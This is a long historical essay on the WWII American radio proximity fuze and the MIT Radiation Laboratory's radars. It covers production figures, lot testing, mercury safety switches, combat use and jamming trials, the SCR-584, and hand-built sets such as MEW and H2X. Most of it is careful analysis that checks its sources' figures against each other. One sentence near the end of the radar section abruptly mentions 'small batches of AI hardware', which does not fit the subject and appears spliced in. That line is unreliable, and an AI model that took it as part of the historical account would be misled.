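More than half of the fuzes were made in the last seven and a half months, an average of about 55,000 a day over 226 days. This is halfway between the 40,000 a day reported for the end of 1944 and the 70,000 reported for the last months, as expected if output rose steadily. *VT Fuzes* gives a different figure for the early period, almost 2 million fuzes delivered by the end of 1943. Using that figure lowers the 1945 average to about 52,000 a day, which still fits the reported rates.

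The contracts for 1942 ($60 million), 1943 ($200 million), 1944 and 1945 add up to the "little more than $1 billion" that *VT Fuzes* gives for the whole program, or about $46 for each of the 22 million fuzes the Navy got by August 1945. That average is a better measure of what the Navy paid than the $18 that the same chapter reports as the cost of a fuze in 1945, down from $732 at the experimental stage. At $18 each, the fuzes made in 1945 would have cost about $225 million, half the value of that year's contracts. The other half may have gone on factories or on fuzes still on order when the war ended, or $18 may have been the price of the cheapest model.

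### Lot testing and safety

Firing a fuze destroys it, so the Navy relied on lot testing, firing a sample from each batch and accepting or rejecting the rest based on the result. In October 1942 each day's 500 fuzes went to the ammunition depot at Mare Island, California, where workers fitted them into 5-inch shells. The depot then flew a tenth of each consignment 3,000 miles to Dahlgren, where the Navy fired them.

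A sample of 50 rounds is large enough to catch a bad batch. If inspectors accepted a batch whenever at least 25 of the 50 rounds worked, a batch with only 30% good fuzes would pass about once in 400 times. The test is much weaker near the 50% limit, and a batch with 45% good fuzes would pass more than a quarter of the time. Because the Navy wanted the weapon at sea as soon as possible, accepting a batch slightly below the limit mattered much less than accepting a very bad one.

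Batch tests at Dahlgren showed whether fuzes worked. To learn why some failed, the laboratory continued its vertical firings, now over fields in Maryland and with shells that gave off a puff of smoke instead of exploding. Porter recalled that at the busiest time the crews often fired and recovered more than 600 rounds a day, including rounds for acceptance tests of production lots. Their record for one day was 785 rounds fired, of which they recovered 770.

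The engineers took the recovered fuzes apart, decided on a change and telephoned it to Crosley, which prepared its line to make the new version the next day. Crosley sent the fuzes to Washington by rail, and the laboratory fitted them into test shells and trucked them to the field. According to Porter, the cycle consistently took two days. Because the factory was already running, every day a fault went unnoticed added to the stock of faulty fuzes.

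Test-firing samples could not establish that the fuzes met Section T's limit of one muzzle burst in a million rounds. If a gun fires n rounds without such a burst, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing by firing alone that the fuzes met the limit would therefore have taken about three million rounds without a burst, or more than 13 years at 600 rounds a day.

The designers put several safety devices in each fuze and inspected the devices separately. If two devices fail independently, each once in a thousand rounds, both fail together only once in a million. One of the safety devices was a mercury switch about a quarter of an inch across. The mercury short-circuited the detonator, so the fuze could not fire while sailors were handling or loading the shell. After the gun fired, the shell's spin forced the mercury out through a porous wall, removing the short circuit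 once the shell was clear of the gun.

The program bought the purest mercury on the market and distilled it again. Inspectors spun samples from each day's switches, timed how long the mercury took to escape, and rejected switches that fell outside set limits. They also tested switches with rough handling and X-rays. Another device destroyed the shell if it missed, to protect friendly ships beyond the target and keep duds from the enemy. Porter wrote that nobody traced any accident of this kind to the fuzes.

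The engineers had to repeat much of this work for each new gun. Guns differed in calibre, muzzle velocity, spin and loading equipment, so the engineers could not simply scale the first fuze up or down. They needed thirty models: eight for the US Navy, four for the British Navy, twelve for the US Army and six for the British Army. The four services also often changed how many of each they wanted.

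The first production model, the Mark 32, was too large for most Army shells and, according to the Naval Historical Center, too difficult to make in the quantities that field artillery would need. A new, narrower battery from National Carbon allowed the engineers to design fuzes for shells as small as 3 inches across. After years of simplifying the design, they produced the Mark 45, which suited howitzers and could be mass-produced. About 80% of the howitzer fuzes worked at a demonstration in 1944. General Leslie McNair seemed to consider that good enough when a colonel told him the engineers were trying to improve on it.

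### First combat, secrecy and jamming

By mid-November 1942 Mare Island had 5,000 finished rounds. The Navy commissioned three scientists from the laboratory as lieutenants, and they went with the rounds to the South Pacific and taught gun crews how to use them. On 5 January 1943 four Japanese bombers attacked an American task force near Guadalcanal, and the cruiser USS Helena shot one down with her second salvo. This was the fuze's first success in combat, less than a year after the order for pilot production.

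During 1943, American ships fired 36,370 five-inch anti-aircraft rounds, about 9,100 of them with proximity fuzes. The Navy credited the proximity-fuzed rounds with 51% of the aircraft shot down, which makes each one about three times as effective as a time-fuzed round. This ratio is only rough because crews did not choose between the two fuzes at random. A Navy study of carrier groups in 1944 and 1945, which NavWeaps reproduces, shows that the ratio varied with the type of attack. Against kamikaze pilots, who flew straight at the ships, gunners fired about 200 proximity rounds or 1,000 time-fuzed rounds for each aircraft they shot down. Against other attackers, the figures were 550 and 1,000. William O'Neil, the naval analyst who supplied these numbers, considered them the sounder ones but wrote that he "would not bet the farm" on them.

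Gunners in 1943 fired less than 1% of the fuzes made by the end of that year. This was partly because the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint American and British command, banned using the fuze anywhere the enemy might recover a dud. The ban allowed firing at sea, where duds sank, but the Chiefs also kept the fuze out of the Atlantic and Mediterranean for about six months because they thought the Germans were more likely than the Japanese to have radio equipment that could detect it.

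The Chiefs made an exception in the summer of 1944 for guns on the English coast firing at V-1 flying bombs, and lifted the rest of the ban that autumn. Field artillery then used the fuze against German troops in the Battle of the Bulge in December. *VT Fuzes*, the official history, records that the Chiefs had recently approved its use over land. A later essay on NavWeaps says General Patton used it there in defiance of orders, but the official history is the better authority on what the Chiefs had approved.

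Most factory workers did not know what they were assembling, and many of their managers knew little more. The Navy classified the words "proximity" and "influence", gave instructions by word of mouth where it could, and kept fuzes under armed guard in transit. It did not give fuze plants the pennants and lapel badges that other war plants received for good production. According to *VT Fuzes*, the Navy feared that an enemy who understood the fuze might copy it or jam it with radio signals.

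Late in the war, the Army asked specialists in radio countermeasures at Wright Field in Ohio to find out whether a bomber could jam the fuze. The Germans had captured an ammunition dump containing many of the new shells during the Battle of the Bulge, and the Army worried that they might copy the fuze and use it against American bombers. Sharpe's *The Radio Proximity Fuze* quotes two participants whom the writer Alfred Price had interviewed. One of the specialists, Lieutenant Jack Bowers, recalled that they had never heard of the fuze, despite their long work on countermeasures. When they asked why nobody had already built a jammer, they learned that the fuze's developers had run their own tests and concluded that jamming was impossible.

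Within two weeks the specialists had a jammer that made fuzes burst early. Over the next three months, at Eglin Field in Florida, a battery of anti-aircraft guns fired about 1,600 live proximity shells, aimed slightly to one side of a B-17 bomber carrying jamming equipment. The trial showed that jamming could make the fuze significantly less effective. The developers' conclusion had stood until then partly because secrecy kept the fuze from the people best qualified to test it.

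## The SCR-584 gun-laying radar

With the proximity fuze, gunners no longer had to predict exactly when a shell should burst, but they still had to send it close to the aircraft. The SCR-584 (for "Set, Complete, Radio") was a gun-laying radar, meaning it supplied the measurements for aiming guns. It tracked an aircraft automatically and sent the aircraft's position to a computer, which pointed the guns ahead of the target. The Rad Lab, which designed the SCR-584, was founded after the British showed Loomis's committee their magnetron in September 1940.

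### The founding of the Rad Lab

The Microwave Committee wanted a central laboratory staffed by research physicists. Britain already had one for radar, and Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* suggests that this example may have been the most important thing the Tizard Mission brought. Young civilian scientists ran much of the British laboratory, and its designs often went into service with small faults unfixed. Robert Watson-Watt, the chief scientist, advised giving the forces "the third best to go on with", because the second best would come too late.

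The committee first considered an airfield in Washington, but the NDRC had no authority to run a laboratory itself and had to contract with an existing institution. MIT had the space and could expand quickly. Karl Compton, MIT's president, also headed the NDRC division responsible for radar. He worried about the effect on the campus and stayed out of the formal decision, but on 17 October 1940 he agreed to take the laboratory. The NDRC approved the contract eight days later. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the founders chose the name "Radiation Laboratory" so that outsiders would assume it did nuclear physics, which was then thought too immature to affect the war.

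Many of the recruits were nuclear physicists, because people who had built particle accelerators knew how to handle powerful high-frequency radio equipment. About 600 scientists came to Boston in late October for a conference on applied nuclear physics. Loomis and Compton invited about two dozen of them to lunch on 30 October, had them sign secrecy agreements and told them what the laboratory was for. Lee DuBridge, a nuclear physicist from the University of Rochester, became director, and Isidor Rabi of Columbia University came to lead the research.

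At the first group meeting, on 11 November, the physicists divided the work on a radar set into seven subjects: pulse modulators (which feed the transmitter short bursts of high voltage), transmitter tubes, antennas, receivers, cathode-ray tubes, theory, and klystrons (low-power microwave tubes). An eighth group had to make the parts work together. Rabi recalled that people "chose up just like a baseball team". By mid-December about 30 physicists were at work.

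They had three projects. The most urgent was a radar for night fighters, since German bombers were attacking British cities at night. The others were a gun-laying radar and a long-range navigation system, later called Loran. The navigation project soon gave up short waves. Its engineers found that waves about 150 metres long, reflected from the upper atmosphere, gave accurate positions more than a thousand miles from the transmitters.

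DuBridge half expected the laboratory to close in 1942. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, he estimated that it would need 3,000 people, six times its size then, to take its designs through engineering, installation and training. Some industrial members of the Microwave Committee objected that this was industry's work. Loomis argued that the laboratory had to follow its designs into use, and the committee recommended the expansion.

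A laboratory of that size also needed a different structure. Edward Bowen, a British radar scientist who had come with the Tizard Mission, proposed three independent units for ground, ship and airborne radar, each making its own components, but the component groups wanted to stay together. In March 1942 DuBridge adopted a compromise in which some divisions developed components for the whole laboratory and others built complete systems for a particular use. The systems groups depended on people they did not control, which caused friction but also spread knowledge among the groups.

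The Radiation Laboratory's staff passed a thousand by the end of 1942 and reached 3,897 in August 1945, made up of 1,189 scientists and engineers, 1,301 other men and 1,407 other women. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives a lower peak of 3,500. In *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, DuBridge (1946) called the laboratory the NDRC's largest single enterprise.

### The first echoes and the single antenna

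Before the magnetron arrived, the best American tube for 10-centimetre waves was a klystron that produced about one watt. The magnetron produced about 15,000 watts. A radar's wave spreads out on the way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo's power falls with the fourth power of the distance. Range therefore grows only with the fourth root of the transmitter's power. The fourth root of 15,000 is about 11, so with the same antenna and receiver, a radar that could detect an aircraft at ten miles with the magnetron would have detected it at less than one mile with the klystron.

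The physicists gave themselves until 6 January 1941 to build a working radar around the magnetron. They put it on the roof of an MIT building, with one antenna to transmit, another to receive, and a wire screen between them. They switched it on on 4 January and within minutes saw echoes from the Boston skyline across the river.

An aircraft had no room for two antennas, so the set had to transmit and receive through one. The receiver's first stage was a crystal detector, a small piece of silicon that did the job of a vacuum tube at frequencies too high for ordinary tubes. Each pulse from the transmitter sent thousands of watts into the line that led to this crystal, and a small fraction of that power could ruin it. A switch had to protect the crystal during the pulse and then let through a very faint echo a few microseconds later. If the switch took ten microseconds to recover, the radar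 could not detect anything within 1.5 kilometres.

Robert Page of the Naval Research Laboratory had already solved this problem for longer waves by short-circuiting the receiver during each pulse, but the Rad Lab needed a solution for 10-centimetre waves. Jim Lawson, one of the few people there with much amateur radio experience, led a team that used a klystron as a buffer in front of the crystal. On 10 January the rooftop radar worked with one antenna, and DuBridge telegraphed Washington: "have succeeded with one eye."

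The night-fighter set first flew on 10 March, in a bomber with a plastic nose that microwaves could pass through. On a 27 March flight, it also detected surfaced submarines three miles away. German submarines were then sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them, while the bombing of Britain was easing. In July a British representative asked the laboratory to concentrate on finding submarines, and DuBridge began to phase out the night-fighter project, which had been the most urgent task in October 1940. Work on the gun-laying radar continued.

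### Conical scanning and automatic tracking

The Army had a gun-laying radar, the SCR-268, but it used a wavelength of about 1.5 metres and its measurements were too rough to aim guns well. In January 1941 the Signal Corps, the Army branch responsible for radar, formally asked for a replacement. The Rad Lab had already chosen an ambitious design in which the antenna would follow the target automatically.

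The production SCR-584 used waves about 11 centimetres long and a dish six feet (1.8 metres) across, so its beam was about 4 degrees wide, or about 700 metres at a range of ten kilometres. An operator who turned the dish until the echo was strongest could find the target's direction only roughly, because the echo hardly changes near the centre of a beam. With a beam of typical shape, a target one mil (a gunners' unit, 1/6,400 of a circle) from the centre returns only about 0.1% less power than one at the centre, a difference no operator could see.

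Conical scanning gets round this by tilting the beam slightly off the dish's axis and spinning it, so that it traces a cone. If the target is on the axis, the echo stays equally strong throughout each turn. If the target is a little above the axis, the echo is stronger when the beam points up and weaker when it points down. The size of this variation shows how far the target is off the axis, and the point in each turn where the echo peaks shows in which direction. If the beam is tilted by one degree, a target one mil off the axis returns about 8% more power on one side of the circle than on the other. The radar could therefore measure angles about 70 times finer than the width of its beam.

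Circuits in the receiver turned the variation into two voltages, one for the motor that swung the dish sideways and one for the motor that tilted it up and down. The motors moved the dish until the variation disappeared. To find a target, the crew used a search mode in which the dish turned four times a minute and gradually changed its elevation, while the echoes appeared on a map-like screen. Once they had chosen an aircraft and it was close enough, the automatic system took over.

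Ivan Getting and Lee Davenport led the work at the Rad Lab. On 31 May 1941 their team connected the rooftop radar to an aircraft gun turret with a camera in place of its guns. A friend flew a light plane around the area, and the photographs showed that the turret followed it accurately.

### The XT-1 truck and the Fort Monroe trials

Officers of the Coast Artillery Board, which tested anti-aircraft equipment for the Army, had visited the laboratory that May and wanted radar of this kind. In June DuBridge approved buying a truck to carry it. The team called the result XT-1, for "experimental truck", and meant to use it for further research. In late November they drove it to Fort Hancock, New Jersey, for its first Army trials, which the attack on Pearl Harbor interrupted.

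The formal trials began at Fort Monroe, Virginia, in February 1942. The Board connected the truck to the T-10 director, an electronic computer designed by Bell Telephone Laboratories. The director calculated the target's speed and course from its changing position, predicted where it would be when the shell arrived, and aimed the guns at that point. A bomber might fly 1.1 kilometres while the shell was in the air, so if the director's estimate of the speed was 5% too high, the shell would miss by about 55 metres. An error in tracking therefore did more harm than the error in position alone, because it also made the prediction less accurate.

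In more than sixty tracking runs, the probable error was less than one mil in angle and about twenty yards in range. At least half of the angles were therefore within one mil of the true value, which is 5 metres at a distance of 5 kilometres. Twenty yards in range corresponds to an error of about an eighth of a microsecond in timing the echo. In firing tests, the guns brought down targets towed by aircraft with as few as eight rounds. Bombers would be harder to hit because towed targets fly steadily, but the Board judged XT-1 "superior to any radio direction finding equipment yet tested" for the purpose.

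The complete system was ready for a demonstration on 1 April 1942. The next day the Signal Corps ordered 1,256 sets, and the order eventually grew to nearly 1,700. Invention & Technology reports that the Army's orders for the radar were worth more than the Boulder Dam project. Bell had been developing its own microwave radar in case the Rad Lab's design failed.

### From the order to Anzio

The Army had ordered more than a thousand copies of XT-1, a research truck that still had to be turned into equipment factories could make and soldiers could repair. The Army's Camp Evans radar laboratory in New Jersey redesigned it to military specifications, according to InfoAge, a museum on the site. The first factory set came in May 1943, 13 months after the order.

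Even then the design was not quite settled. InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584* (1943), a secret progress report that Camp Evans wrote that August, mentions requirements that the Army had revised in December 1942, eight months after placing the order. General Electric and Westinghouse had each built their first production models, which were in design approval tests at Camp Davis, North Carolina. Rad Lab staff visiting the General Electric plant had found a fault in the receiver. One of its tubes was oscillating at about 220 megahertz when it should only have been amplifying, and later stages turned the oscillation into a false signal. Camp Evans asked for an extra resistor in the leads of two tubes and a new route for one wire. The repair was trivial, but finding the fault had required specialists to examine a finished chassis.

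To check that later sets performed as well as the first ones, Camp Evans also proposed that Camp Davis test the first set each company delivered in each of the next four months. A radar that passed could still go to the troops, whereas lot testing of fuzes used up one fuze in ten. The same report describes a plan to test the endurance of a newer version by running it eight hours a day for a total of 5,000 hours. If that figure is correct, the test would have taken 625 days and ended at about the same time as the war in Europe.

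The report treats General Electric and Westinghouse as the main contractors. Chrysler's role is less clear. FortWiki's *SCR 584* lists it as a third builder, and Tactical Notebook's *Repurposing Radar* credits it with 1,837 sets, more than the usual figure for the Army's entire order. An automobile manufacturer made precision antenna mounts for the Rad Lab's radars. If it was Chrysler, the 1,837 may be the number of mounts it made, including spares, while the other two companies assembled the complete sets. InfoAge gives a total of more than 2,000 units.

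The Army first used the SCR-584 in combat in February 1944 at Anzio, Italy, where German aircraft were attacking the Allied beachhead. German jamming had made the older radars there useless. Invention & Technology calls the SCR-584 "amazingly effective" against dive bombers but gives no count of aircraft shot down, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The Navy already had a shipboard version, built by General Electric, working on the carriers Bunker Hill and Enterprise by October 1943.

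The radar reached Anzio 22 months after it was ordered. The Army had hoped to have it in service in late 1943, so it was only a few months late. Accounts of the last months before Anzio blame administrative problems without explaining them. The 13 months before the first delivery are easier to explain. Companies that had never worked with microwaves had to learn to build the sets, and a set with the same dimensions as the prototype did not necessarily perform like it.

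The wait mattered because German aircraft had become much less of a danger to American ground troops by the time most of the sets arrived. Tactical Notebook reports that the Army had disbanded many anti-aircraft battalions by the end of 1944. Troops also used the radar to guide aircraft to targets on the ground, detect vehicles, and track German shells back to the guns that had fired them.

### The combined system against the V-1

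In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jet aircraft loaded with explosive, at London. The V-1 was fast and hard to hit, but it flew straight and level, as gun directors' calculations assumed a target would. Britain's Anti-Aircraft Command had asked for both the SCR-584 and the proximity fuze. Both started to arrive in numbers that summer, as the command moved its guns to the south-east coast, where they could fire freely.

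Each part of the system dealt with a different source of error. The radar measured the bomb's position by day or night and through cloud. The M9, the production version of Bell's director, predicted where the bomb would be and could aim four 90-millimetre guns at once. The fuze compensated for small errors in the predicted range.

In the first week on the coast, the guns destroyed 17% of the flying bombs that entered their belt. The share reached 60% by 23 August and 74% in the last week of the month, with 82% on the best day. Invention & Technology states that guns controlled by the SCR-584 shot down 85% of the flying bombs in the campaign, but that cannot be the average because it exceeds the best day's figure.

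The number of shells fired for each bomb destroyed reportedly fell from 2,500 to 100, a 25-fold improvement, while the share of bombs destroyed rose only about fourfold. Both changes could have happened over the same weeks only if the guns went from firing about 425 shells at each incoming bomb to about 74. The 2,500 may instead describe the guns before they had the new equipment.

The devices' effects multiply, so it makes little sense to divide the credit among them. Suppose that better tracking and prediction made a shell five times as likely to pass close to a bomb, and that the fuze made a shell passing that close five times as likely to destroy it. Together they would make each shell 25 times as effective. Removing either improvement would reduce that effectiveness by 80%, so if each were credited with the loss its absence would cause, the two shares would total 160%.

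The guns had also moved that summer, and their crews were learning to use unfamiliar equipment against a new kind of target, so some of the rise from 17% to 74% probably came from practice. Separating these effects would require results from batteries that had the radar without the fuze, or the fuze without the radar, and the weekly totals do not distinguish them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives the main credit to another Rad Lab design, the long-range microwave early-warning radar, which it says "effectively nullified" the V-1 threat to London. Early warning helped the defenders, but guns brought the bombs down on the coast, and the early-warning radar could not aim them.

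## Radar sets built by hand while factories prepared

The Army waited 13 months for its first factory-built SCR-584, and troops first used it in combat nine months after that. For several other radars, the Rad Lab and a small workshop nearby built the first sets by hand and sent them to the front while manufacturers were still preparing for production.

### The gap between demonstration and production

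After Pearl Harbor the armed forces wanted microwave radar within months, even if only a few dozen sets, but no organization had the job of supplying them. Military research groups considered their work finished once they had demonstrated a device. Purchasing offices objected to buying equipment whose design was not yet standardized for mass production. A radar that impressed officers in trials could therefore still be a year or more from reaching the troops.

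The Rad Lab had also originally planned to hand over its designs early. Its staff would build a breadboard model (a working circuit laid out for testing), the Army or Navy would try it, and a manufacturer would do the rest. *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of the OSRD, quotes DuBridge as later saying that this was "possible only in a very few cases" (Baxter, 1968).

A factory copy often failed to match the prototype because at microwave wavelengths the shape of a circuit affects how it works. An extra centimetre of wire makes no difference in a household radio, where the waves are hundreds of metres long, but it is a tenth of a wave at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. Two parallel conductors 2.5 centimetres long (a quarter of a wavelength) and joined at the far end would short-circuit a battery, but they act on the wave like a break in the circuit. Ordinary wiring also wasted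 too much power, so engineers sent the waves through hollow metal pipes called waveguides, which they nicknamed "plumbing". A factory could follow the drawings and still get a bend or a joint slightly wrong.

The remedy was for designers and manufacturers to work together. The Rad Lab sent people to the factories, or companies sent engineers to Cambridge to help build the prototype, as Philco, a radio manufacturer, began doing in January 1943. This took a lot of staff time because the laboratory dealt with more than a hundred industrial contractors. One supplier of waveguide parts had previously made car locks.

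### The Research Construction Company

According to Baxter, the Rad Lab's first crash program was a batch of 15 night-fighter radars that the Army requested in February 1941 for early models of the P-61 aircraft. The laboratory also built two sets for another aircraft, the A-20. One went to California soon after Pearl Harbor, and for a time the plane carrying it was the only night fighter on the West Coast that could find an enemy in the dark. The laboratory lent the other set and two engineers to Bell Telephone Laboratories, where the set helped Bell's engineers design the production model.

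In September 1941 the NDRC authorized a separate model shop. Research Corporation, a foundation with Bush and Compton on its board, set it up as the Research Construction Company. Research Corporation's *Research Corp, MIT Aided WWII Microwave Projects* (2012) places the company in a 20,000-square-foot building down the street from the Rad Lab. The company worked for the government on a "no-profit and no-loss" basis, which reduced Bush's conflict of interest. Under a secret memorandum of January 1942, it was to build models for the armed forces to test, and some would go back to the laboratory for further development.

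Ten days after Pearl Harbor, the shop received an order for 50 radars, and building sets for combat soon became its main work. The program, which became known as "red ticket" procurement, delivered more than $30 million worth of equipment to the Army and Navy from 1943 to 1945, and it took 22% of the money allocated to the NDRC's radar division.

The Research Construction Company did not make all of this itself, if Research Corporation is right that its output for the whole war was $12 million. Other firms probably filled many of the red-ticket orders, though the $12 million figure may also leave out parts that the company bought from suppliers.

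### Industry's objection

The early crash orders raised the question of how far a university laboratory should go into production. The Microwave Committee included representatives of Bell, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry. Some industrial members opposed DuBridge's expansion in early 1942 as an intrusion on their work. They also thought the laboratory was the wrong kind of organisation for engineering. The committee sided with Loomis, who wanted the laboratory to "follow through" until its designs were in use.

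The companies stood to gain from keeping the work, but their argument also had merit. Philco had just taken three weeks to make the first 26 American sets of a device that identified friendly aircraft to radar operators. For a later airborne search radar, its engineers developed long assembly lines and several hundred test instruments, which the Rad Lab could hardly have done.

The identification set, however, was an adaptation of a British design. Philco's speed shows what a good manufacturer could do once someone had settled how the device should work, but with microwave radar that was usually still unsettled. DuBridge's experience with breadboard models supports Loomis on this point. The Rad Lab and its model shop built sets in batches of dozens, and companies handled production in the thousands.

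Baxter records that some people in the NDRC later thought the laboratory was too large to run efficiently and wanted to divide it among several universities. The NDRC rejected the idea, and the staff grew from 1,700 to 2,700 during 1943.

### Fifty SCR-582s and the anti-submarine sets

The order of 17 December 1941 was for the SCR-582, a ground radar that searched for ships and low-flying aircraft. It resembled a set the Rad Lab had installed on the destroyer USS Semmes that May. Both had a plan position indicator, a round screen on which a bright line turns in step with the antenna and draws a map centred on the radar.

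The Research Construction Company built all 50 sets in 1942. American forces used five of them in the invasion of North Africa that November, less than 11 months after the order. These were the first microwave ground radars used in combat. Two improved versions went to the Panama Canal, where the existing long-wave radars had trouble detecting low-flying aircraft.

The SCR-584 took twice as long as the SCR-582 to get from order to combat, but the comparison is a little unfair to the factories because the SCR-582 did not have to track a target automatically or aim guns. The shop also had to make 50 sets, while General Electric and Westinghouse were preparing to make more than a thousand.

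Submarines were a more urgent problem that winter. In January and February 1942, Army aircraft without radar flew 8,000 hours off the American coast and attacked only four U-boats. In February, ten B-18 bombers arrived in Boston to receive hand-built microwave sets. On the night of 1 April, the crew of one B-18 detected a U-boat 11 miles away, followed the echo to it and bombed it.

The Research Construction Company also made 17 sets for Liberators, the long-range bombers that Britain was using as patrol planes. Fourteen reached the British between August and December 1942, in time for a campaign against U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay.

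### Microwave Early Warning

In early 1942, when Americans still feared a Japanese air attack on the West Coast, the Rad Lab physicist Luis Alvarez conceived a powerful radar called Microwave Early Warning, or MEW. It transmitted pulses of about a megawatt and could detect aircraft up to 200 miles away. Its antenna had a row of 106 small radiating elements in front of a reflector 25 feet (7.6 metres) wide, which produced a beam only 0.8 degrees across. The complete system weighed 66 tonnes.

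The first antennas also sent strong beams to the sides, so an aircraft several degrees away could appear to be straight ahead. In May 1942 Alvarez placed a second set of elements between the first and reversed every other one, which suppressed the false beams.

The prototype went to Florida for trials in the summer of 1943. The Camp Evans report from that August, which InfoAge reproduces, says the crew plotted 9,000 to 11,000 targets in eight hours, some of them 160 to 180 miles away. That is about 20 a minute, so the count presumably includes repeated positions of the same aircraft. The report describes the result as excellent for a crew without much experience.

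General Electric received an order for 100 sets that summer. An early schedule had called for 25 in 1943 and 75 in 1944, but Camp Evans did not finish the final specifications until August 1943, and the Army no longer expected factory sets before early 1945. The Rad Lab agreed to build five sets by hand, and these were the only ones available for operations during the war.

The first crash-built set reached Start Point, on the Devon coast of England, in January 1944. On 20 March, before engineers had installed its communications, trainee operators noticed a formation 170 miles out over the Atlantic. They telephoned a nearby station. Its radar could not detect the aircraft, but its staff identified them as 14 lost American bombers with 140 men aboard, preparing to come down in the sea. Controllers gave the pilots their position and directed them home.

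On D-Day the Start Point operators controlled fighter patrols off Brittany, sent fighter-bombers to targets and helped find airmen in the Channel. Another set, which engineers had spread over 17 vehicles to make it mobile, landed on Omaha Beach six days after the invasion. When the V-1 attacks began, the Start Point set moved to Hastings, where it could detect the bombs at 130 miles, more than 20 miles farther than any other radar. The extra range gave at least three more minutes of warning for a bomb flying at 400 miles an hour.

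Early delivery did not guarantee early use. A fourth set reached the Pacific island of Saipan in September 1944, but the local command thought its older radars were good enough and left the new one idle. Then Japanese aircraft made low-level attacks that the older radars missed. By New Year the MEW was on top of the island's highest mountain, and on 3 January it detected a raid 120 miles away, in time for fighters to intercept.

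### H2X and bombing through cloud

The American Eighth Air Force, based in England, had planned to bomb Germany in daylight from high altitude, but crews had to see their targets, and clouds often hid them. A bomber's radar could map the ground through cloud, because water reflects most of the beam away from the aircraft and looks dark on the screen, while buildings send more of it back and look bright. Britain's H2S radar did this at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. The Rad Lab developed H2X, a 3-centimetre version, to get a sharper picture.

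For an antenna of a given size, a shorter wavelength produces a narrower beam. With an antenna 75 centimetres across, a 10-centimetre beam would be about 9 degrees wide, or 1,300 metres at a distance of 8 kilometres. A 3-centimetre beam would be about 400 metres wide at that distance, narrow enough to separate many features that the longer wavelength would blur together.

The first batch of hand-built sets went into 12 B-17 bombers, which arrived at Alconbury, England, in early October 1943. Each bomber led a formation as its pathfinder, and the other crews released their bombs when it did. By the end of the year, bombers carrying these 12 sets were reportedly leading 90% of American bombing missions.

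Bombing with these sets was imprecise, with an average miss of about two miles. If the bombs scattered evenly in all directions around the aiming point and thinned out with distance, fewer than one in a hundred would have landed within 1,000 feet of it. A force bombing this way could hit a city but would rarely hit a particular factory. General Jimmy Doolittle, who took command of the Eighth Air Force in January 1944, preferred to send ten times as many aircraft as a target should have needed rather than wait for a more accurate radar.

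Baxter credits radar bombing with keeping up such steady pressure that Germany and Japan could not rebuild what the bombers had destroyed. That claim is hard to test, and he was writing the official history of the organisation that paid for the radar. The first H2X sets clearly let the bombers attack more often, but with much poorer aim.

### Sending the designers with the equipment

Crash-built sets went overseas before anyone had tested them systematically, and often only their builders knew how to install them and keep them working. Two Rad Lab staff members accompanied the 12 H2X bombers to Alconbury for this reason. The laboratory could not have supported mass-produced sets this way. At that ratio of one specialist to six sets, 6,000 sets would have needed 1,000 specialists, most of the Rad Lab's scientific staff even at its peak.

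During 1942 and 1943 the laboratory sent people to Britain case by case. DuBridge asked for a permanent organisation on 9 September 1943, and the NDRC approved the British Branch of the Radiation Laboratory on 1 October. It occupied huts at Great Malvern, beside Britain's main radar laboratory. In July 1944 it had 99 people: 78 from the Rad Lab, 11 from manufacturers and 10 British employees. John Trump, an MIT engineer, ran it from February 1944 and kept it open on British holidays, partly because he thought it immoral for Americans to take holidays.

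H2X took about half of the branch's effort in the winter of 1943–44. The staff maintained the hand-built sets, built a trainer for operators and developed a camera to photograph the radar screen. Because they were in England, they could also discuss German radar and jamming directly with the air forces. That information was so secret that it was difficult to send across the Atlantic.

In the spring of 1944 the branch's engineers devised Micro-H, a system that partly made up for H2X's poor aim. It needed no new equipment on the aircraft, because the radar already on board measured the plane's position from radio beacons on the ground. Commanders doubted the system until that autumn.

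Edward Bowles, the War Department's chief adviser on radar, was sceptical of the arrangement. He preferred to send specialists only after a survey had found a need for them, and he expected the branch's engineers to understand the equipment better than the operations. Louis Ridenour, one of the Rad Lab's leaders, partly agreed, saying that technical people tended to overrate "gadgetry" and ignore how crews used it. Placing engineers at air bases was one way to correct that. In November 1944 Trump joined Bowles's advisory group, which ended the rivalry between the two organisations.

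### First useful quantity and mass production

By June 1943 factories had delivered nearly 6,000 radars designed by the Rad Lab, and the armed forces had another 22,000 on order. Output was passing 2,000 a month, so the 50 SCR-582s would have been less than a day's production. The $30 million of red-ticket equipment was about 2% of the $1.5 billion spent on the laboratory's designs.

The small batches mattered because a few units can change what an army or air force can do. How many are needed depends on how many people each unit serves. One MEW could cover a region hundreds of miles across, and one H2X set could guide a whole formation, so five MEWs and 12 H2X sets had a large effect. An SCR-584 served a single battery of guns. Proximity fuzes were needed in far larger numbers because each one worked only once, and the Navy's first shipment to the Pacific was already 5,000 rounds. For small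 batches of AI hardware, the useful number would also depend on the job.

The time saved by building sets by hand also varied. The Rad Lab built the prototype of the SM, a radar for directing fighters from aircraft carriers, and installed it on the new carrier Lexington in March 1943. General Electric finished its first production set that August, so the Navy gained five months on one ship. With MEW the gain was about a year, and the war in Europe ended only a few months after the date when the Army had expected its first factory set.

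## Fuzes and microwave radar in Britain and Germany

Knowledge alone did not make the American programs fast. Britain had a working radio fuze circuit before Section T existed but did not mass-produce its own shell fuze. Germany had better radars than the United States in 1939 but did not have microwave radar early in the war.

### Britain's fuze and its missing valve

On 30 October 1939 William Butement, a British radar designer, proposed two kinds of radio fuze. In one, a ground radar would track the shell, and an operator would signal it to burst when it reached the target's range. In the other, the shell would carry its own transmitter and detect the Doppler beat, as the American fuzes later did. Butement and two colleagues, Edward Shire and Amherst Thomson, formally proposed the second kind in May 1940. They tested a circuit by moving a sheet of tin near it, then connected the circuit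 to a camera on a tower. A passing aircraft triggered the camera, and the photograph showed the aircraft's distance. In June the British fired rockets carrying prototype fuzes at targets hung from balloons.

A fuze fired from a gun needed tougher vacuum tubes. The physicist John Cockcroft had started work on them at Pye, a radio manufacturer, in September 1939, but Pye's tubes did not work reliably until 6 August 1941. As a stopgap, the British ordered 20,000 hearing-aid tubes from Western Electric and RCA in 1940, and an American naval team correctly guessed what they were for. At five tubes per fuze, the order was enough for 4,000 fuzes, fewer than the US Navy's first shipment to the Pacific.

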